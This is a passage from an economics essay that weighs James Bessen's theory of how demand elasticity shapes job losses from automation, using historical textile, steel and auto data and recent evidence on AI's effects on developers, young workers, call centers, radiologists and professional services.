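The model assumes that no close substitute is getting cheaper at the same time. All three products had substitutes, but Bessen argues that these improved slowly and were soon displaced. Households made most wool and linen for themselves. In Philadelphia in 1820, wool cost 75 cents a pound and cotton sheeting 15 cents, and the price of wool fell only slowly. Iron rails were cheaper than steel rails until 1883, though steel rails lasted much longer, and production of iron rails ended once steel became cheaper. Output of carriages, buggies and sulkies, which motor vehicles replaced, fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921.

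These examples support the assumption about prices, but they also suggest that some of the elastic demand came from replacing older products. A buyer who gives up a buggy for a car adds one vehicle to Bessen's count, although the total number of vehicles in use hasn't changed. A new product can take over a market like that only once, so part of the high early elasticity may reflect the size of the market each industry took from older products, as well as how much people wanted cloth or transport. Bessen notes that steel may itself have lost some of its market in cars and cans to aluminum and other materials since the 1970s.

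Bessen's figures for American cloth consumption include imported cloth but not imported clothing, so they omit the foreign cloth in a shirt made abroad. He therefore stops the textile sample in 1995, just before imports reached a third of the apparel market. He stops the steel sample in 1982 because imports of machinery and metal products rose sharply over the next five years. Bessen reports that small changes in these cutoff years do not alter the inverted U.

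Clothing imports began before 1996, so the figures must already have missed a good deal of cloth in the years before the cutoff. True demand was growing faster than measured demand, so the elasticity of 0.02 for 1995 is probably too low. But only a very large correction would bring it anywhere near 1.

### Technology and trade in the job losses

Bessen also uses the fitted curves to estimate how many of the lost jobs technology accounts for. He predicts employment from productivity and demand, without the correction for imports, and compares the predicted losses with the actual ones. Between 1950 and 2011, the textile industry lost 334,000 production workers, and the model predicts a loss of 238,000, or 71 percent. In steel, it predicts 361,000 of 450,000 lost jobs, or 80 percent. Bessen attributes the rest to causes including trade, the recession and perhaps changing tastes.

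The model fits textiles much less well after 1995. It accounts for 202,000 of the 230,000 jobs lost from 1950 to 1995, or 88 percent, but only 36,000 of the 104,000 lost from 1995 to 2011, or 35 percent. Bessen attributes most of the later losses to the collapse of American clothing manufacturers, which had been the mills' customers. Import penetration for cloth itself was still low, at 8.9 percent in 2005.

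"Technology" in this comparison means productivity growth that demand failed to offset, but trade can affect productivity too. If foreign competition closes the least efficient mills, average output per hour rises even if the surviving mills buy no new machines. Bessen's method would count the resulting job losses as technological. His estimates of technology's share of job losses could therefore be too high, especially after 1995, when he also extends the demand curve beyond the years he used to fit it.

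### A test with computers

In the 2017 draft, Bessen also tests the theory on a newer technology, computers. If two centuries of falling prices have left demand for manufactured goods more satiated than demand for most services, computers should do more harm to employment in manufacturing than elsewhere. He measures computer use with six government surveys between 1984 and 2003, which asked people whether they directly used a computer at work. For each of 227 industries, he relates the share of hours worked by computer users to the growth in total hours until the next survey, or until 2007 for the last survey.

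In the basic regression, average computer use is associated with a loss of about 3 percent of hours a year in manufacturing and a gain of about 1 percent in other industries. The manufacturing loss and the difference between the two results are statistically significant, but the gain in other industries is not. The pattern holds when Bessen accounts for how easily firms can move the work offshore and how much education it requires. Adjusting for import competition also makes little difference.

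Other methods give different results. When Bessen compares each industry only with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between industries, computer use is associated with job losses in both manufacturing and other industries. The implied loss in manufacturing is 9 percent a year, which is implausibly large for an effect of computers alone. The difference between manufacturing and other industries remains significant.

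Fast-growing industries may also buy more computers, so Bessen uses each industry's share of desk jobs, based on job descriptions from 1977, as an instrument for computer use. With this instrument, computer use is associated with growth of about 2.5 percent a year outside manufacturing and has no detectable effect within it, though the difference between the two groups is no longer statistically significant. He defends the instrument by showing that desk occupations did not grow significantly faster than others in the 1960s and 1970s, but did from the 1980s on. Computers could explain that change, but so could anything else that favored office work after 1980.

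Even a stable result would be indirect evidence, because Bessen assumes that demand is less elastic in manufacturing and does not measure it. He mentioned the test in the abstract of the 2017 draft, but not in the abstracts of the February 2019 revision or the published article.

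## What the chapter says about AI and how it has fared

Bessen predicts that employment in an industry will grow if AI takes over only some of the tasks in a job and buyers respond strongly to lower prices. If AI mainly cuts costs in markets where demand is already met, those industries will lose jobs, although the economy as a whole may not. He limits the forecast to the next "ten or twenty years", which would end between 2027 and 2037 if counted from the 2017 conference. He adds that buyers in the markets AI enters may be quite unlike buyers of cloth, steel and cars.

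Almost any outcome can fit a forecast of this kind, because one can attribute job growth to elastic demand and job losses to satiated demand. Testing it requires measuring the elasticity separately from the change in employment, and Bessen leaves the demand response to AI as a question for research. He makes firmer predictions that automation will remain mostly partial and that elasticities will change slowly in services that computers have already made cheaper. He also expects AI to eliminate jobs in some occupations and create them in others, which could be "highly disruptive" for workers who have to retrain or move, even if total employment stays high.

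### The case for partial automation

For his main evidence, Bessen compares the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census with the occupations of 2010. Most still existed in some form. Some had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because newer technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He attributes only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. According to Time, the count comes from his 2016 working paper.

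The count is good evidence that complete automation was rare in those sixty years. It is weaker evidence about job losses, because an occupation that loses nine-tenths of its workers still counts as surviving. It also leaves out occupations that technology made obsolete, such as telegraph operator. Elastic demand for telegrams would not have helped telegraph operators once people had telephones.

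Bessen's second argument is that AI and computers had been automating office work for decades without large job losses. A fully automatic system for loan applications went into use in 1972, and an AI system for detecting credit fraud in 1987. Software later took over much of the search through electronic documents in lawsuits, yet the number of paralegals rose as the market for that software boomed. He also cites two studies that found, if anything, a modest rise in employment after firms adopted computer technology. The paralegal example is only a correlation, because the volume of electronic documents was also growing, which could have created work for paralegals even if cheaper searches had not led lawyers to order more of them.

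Bessen gives two reasons for not looking beyond twenty years. Markets that are elastic now may become saturated, and fast progress brings that point closer. AI may also become able to replace people completely in many more occupations.

### What AI could not do in 2017

Bessen also argued from what AI could do at the time, writing that "today's AI fails miserably at other tasks that humans perform". That was accurate when each system did one narrow thing. In *Should We Be Reassured* (2019), another chapter of the same volume, the Harvard economist Jason Furman wrote that engineers had to customize deep learning for each application, that AI had progressed less in logical reasoning, and that the most popular machine translator was still less accurate than a human.

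These descriptions are out of date. A single general-purpose model can now translate a contract, write software and answer a customer's complaint. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, report that AI scores on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. They also cite a comparison in which AI matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on economically valuable tasks. AI systems have improved a good deal since then.

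Automation may still be mostly partial, but the census evidence is now weaker support for that expectation because it comes from machines that could each do only a few things. Bessen's reasoning has shifted. In 2017 he pointed to tasks that AI did badly, while in 2026 he writes that people still have to design new software products and verify that the code does what the design requires.

Bessen's guess about where complete automation would come first has held up better. He named some driving and warehouse jobs, and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, also singles out trucking and warehousing in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. Imas argues that a job with few tasks is at greater risk because automating the last one saves the firm a whole salary. If a job has twenty tasks, automating one of them still leaves a worker to pay. Roughly 3 million Americans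 drive trucks, and companies such as Aurora and Kodiak already run driverless trucks commercially on limited routes. A reader commented on the essay that office jobs may look safe, and even become more valuable, until firms have automated nearly every task, and then disappear quickly.

### Software developers since 2022

In March 2026, Bessen applied his theory to software in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*. He reports that about 2.5 million people worked as software developers in the United States that February, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Productivity, which he measures as inflation-adjusted software output per developer, grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 through 2025. Output grew about 9.3 percent a year, and he concludes that demand has been elastic enough to create jobs.

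He doesn't say clearly which years the 9.3 percent covers. If it covered only the period since 2022, the number of developers would have grown about 3 percent a year, but the rise of 400,000 implies more than 5 percent. So the figure probably covers the whole period since 2003.

The larger difficulty is that output growing faster than productivity is not evidence about price. Since Bessen defines productivity as output per developer, output grows faster than productivity whenever the number of developers grows, for any reason at all. To get from there to an elasticity, one has to separate the sales that came from lower prices from the sales that would have come anyway:

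output growth = ε × productivity growth + growth from other causes

This version assumes that buyers receive the full productivity gain as lower prices. Bessen reports that output per developer rose 150 percent between 2003 and 2025, or about 4.3 percent a year. If nothing else had raised demand, ε would be about 2.2. But incomes also grew, smartphones spread, and firms moved much of their business online. If such changes alone would have raised software sales by 5 percent a year, ε is about 1. At 6 percent, ε is below 0.8, which would mean that better tools were reducing the number of developers firms needed even as total employment grew. Population growth likewise raised demand in the later decades of the cotton boom.

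AI may also have raised demand for developers directly since 2022, because companies need people to build AI products. The chapter allows for new demand for software like this, but this demand is not a response to cheaper code.

Bessen argues that since developers more than doubled their output while their numbers grew, a further gain of 50 percent should create jobs too. But in his model demand becomes less elastic as a product gets cheaper, which is a reason for caution. He says the response of demand has been stable for decades. New kinds of software that kept adding new uses could explain this, but then future jobs depend on new uses continuing to appear. He calls the recent productivity data preliminary and accepts that the trend could reverse if people stopped wanting new or better software, or if AI could produce it without human labor. He also warns of substantial job losses in occupations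 where demand is less elastic.

### Young workers and firms that adopt AI

Total employment can hide losses among particular workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could speed up or take over their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent.

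Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Inelastic demand alone doesn't explain this pattern well. Junior and senior accountants serve the same clients, so weak demand for accounting should eventually reduce the number of both. If AI is the cause, a more likely explanation is that it does much of the work firms used to give beginners. Records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude support this. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to do tasks for them, but there was no similar decline where people mostly used it to assist their own work.

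Causes other than AI could account for part of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find an 18-percentage-point difference in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but it falls to 9 points after they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. That adjustment could remove the effect of something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at what colleges teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much smaller in a national survey, at about 2 points (statistically indistinguishable from zero), compared with 13 in the payroll data.

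Brookings, a research organization in Washington, reviewed the evidence on AI and employment and found it inconclusive. Measures of exposure to AI conflict, firms hired too many people during the pandemic, and one study found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address some of these points in their August 2026 update. Their estimate barely changes when they adjust for sensitivity to interest rates. Exposed occupations did boom during the pandemic, but they had lost their lead over other occupations by November 2022 and kept losing ground for more than three years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

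Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, come closer to a causal estimate, though for an earlier generation of AI. They used résumés from 2010 to 2023 to find employees who built AI applications, and compared descriptions of those applications with the tasks of other workers in the same firms. Firms that adopt AI may be unusual in other ways, so the researchers relied on firms' tendency to recruit from the same universities year after year. If a firm's usual universities began producing more AI specialists, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply, whatever its own prospects.

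An occupation whose average exposure across tasks was one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5 percent of its share of the firm's employment over five years. But when exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose about 7.5 percent. Hampole and colleagues explain the difference by comparing a customer service chatbot, which affects most of what a service worker does, with software that files expense reports and frees people for other work. The 7.5 percent rise is good evidence for Bessen's distinction between partial and complete automation.

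Firms that adopted AI also increased their sales and employment, enough that the overall effect on exposed occupations was small. This growth is consistent with Bessen's demand effect, but it could have come with little or no growth in the industry. A firm that cuts its prices can take customers from its rivals, which an industry as a whole cannot do, so demand for one firm's product is usually more elastic than demand for the industry's.

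### Call centers and radiology

Call centers are a better candidate for inelastic demand. In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reported that worldwide headcount was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly year-on-year comparisons since 2009, only the last eight show a decline. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew in step with other office work before ChatGPT, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring is an unlikely explanation there.

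People probably don't want many more conversations about lost parcels when support gets cheaper. Suppose that AI lets each worker resolve 15 percent more problems an hour, as researchers found in a study of AI assistance for support workers. If ε is 0.3 and the price falls in line with productivity, hours of work fall about 9 percent, even though people still handle every case. A loss of 5.3 percent therefore doesn't require complete automation. But chatbots do resolve some cases without any human, and headcount alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

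In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centers and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This category is broader than call centers, so the figures may not conflict with Revelio Labs' count. Lower costs could have won more business for Philippine firms. Work could also have moved there from richer countries, where the worldwide decline began. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI makes it easier to trade labor across borders by reducing language barriers. Such a shift would add jobs at Philippine firms even if worldwide demand for support were inelastic. The Straits Times adds that American proposals to discourage offshoring could reduce future hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

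Radiology has become the standard example of a failed forecast. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later radiologists are in short supply, and some hospitals and imaging centers have had backlogs of more than a month, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that American regulators have cleared. These products can spot possible tumors, flag urgent scans and help draft reports. Radiologists still check findings against a patient's history, decide how urgent a case is and sign the report.

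This fits Bessen's expectation of partial automation well, but it is weak evidence that demand is elastic. An aging population needs more scans at any price. Insurance pays much of the cost, so patients may hardly notice if a scan becomes cheaper to read. And while there is a backlog, faster reading would at first just shorten the wait. The number of radiologists employed during that time depends on how many people have trained, so employment is a poor guide to how demand would respond to lower prices.

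### Unmet demand for professional services

For lawyers, accountants and consultants, the disagreement is about how much work customers would buy if it cost less. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, expects cheaper services to expand these professions (Angelo 2026, *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*). He relies on the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Bessen's condition that ε be above 1 is the same idea applied to labor instead of coal.

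Angelo replies that firms may already have been meeting most of the demand. He points out that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew, with the growth going to a smaller number of more skilled accountants. He also notes that cash machines did not increase the employment of bank tellers in the long run. However, he also cites a December 2025 report by the investment company Vanguard, which found that jobs and real wages grew faster in the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labor market. This fits Slok's view, but like the software figures, it does not show that lower prices caused the growth in employment.

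Even a large unmet demand might not help the professions. Many people who cannot afford a lawyer would like a will or advice on a lease. If AI lets lawyers do more in an hour, some of these people will hire one. If they can get the document directly from an AI system, they will use more legal services, but lawyers will do none of the extra work. Bessen's mechanism requires both new customers and some human work for each of them. He does not show that services would gain the new customers. He asks readers to "suppose" that demand for many financial and health services is highly elastic, and cites no estimates.

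Imas also argues that whether a sector loses jobs to AI depends on two things, demand elasticity and the number of tasks in each job. Most research on AI and work has measured exposure, which shows little about either. Yank-Jacobs (2026) reports in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* that Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data. By his own argument, the data would need to include elasticities across the whole economy, because the elasticity for software doesn't show how elastic demand is for legal advice or customer support.

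### Whether a repeat of the past would be reassuring

Furman questions how much comfort workers should take even if AI turns out like earlier technologies. He worries "that this time could be the same". Over the long run, about 95 percent of Americans who wanted a job could find one, but this was partly because wages adjusted. Workers with only a high school degree earned over 70 percent as much as college graduates in 1975, but just over 50 percent as much in 2016. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one fell from 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent in 2016. Furman thinks technology may explain part of this, along with trade and weak support for workers. Economists expect displaced workers to find new jobs eventually, but he warns that the "short run" before they do could last for decades.

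Bessen's forecast is compatible with all of this, because it concerns the number of jobs in an industry, and he mentions the disruption himself. But Furman shows that a good result for employment can leave out a lot. Furman also expected automation to hit less educated workers hardest, citing an estimate that 44 percent of jobs held by people without a high school degree needed highly automatable skills, against 1 percent of jobs held by college graduates. Hampole and colleagues instead find that the tasks of higher-paid occupations are more exposed to AI.

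Former call center workers are now going through the kind of transition that concerns Bessen. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.
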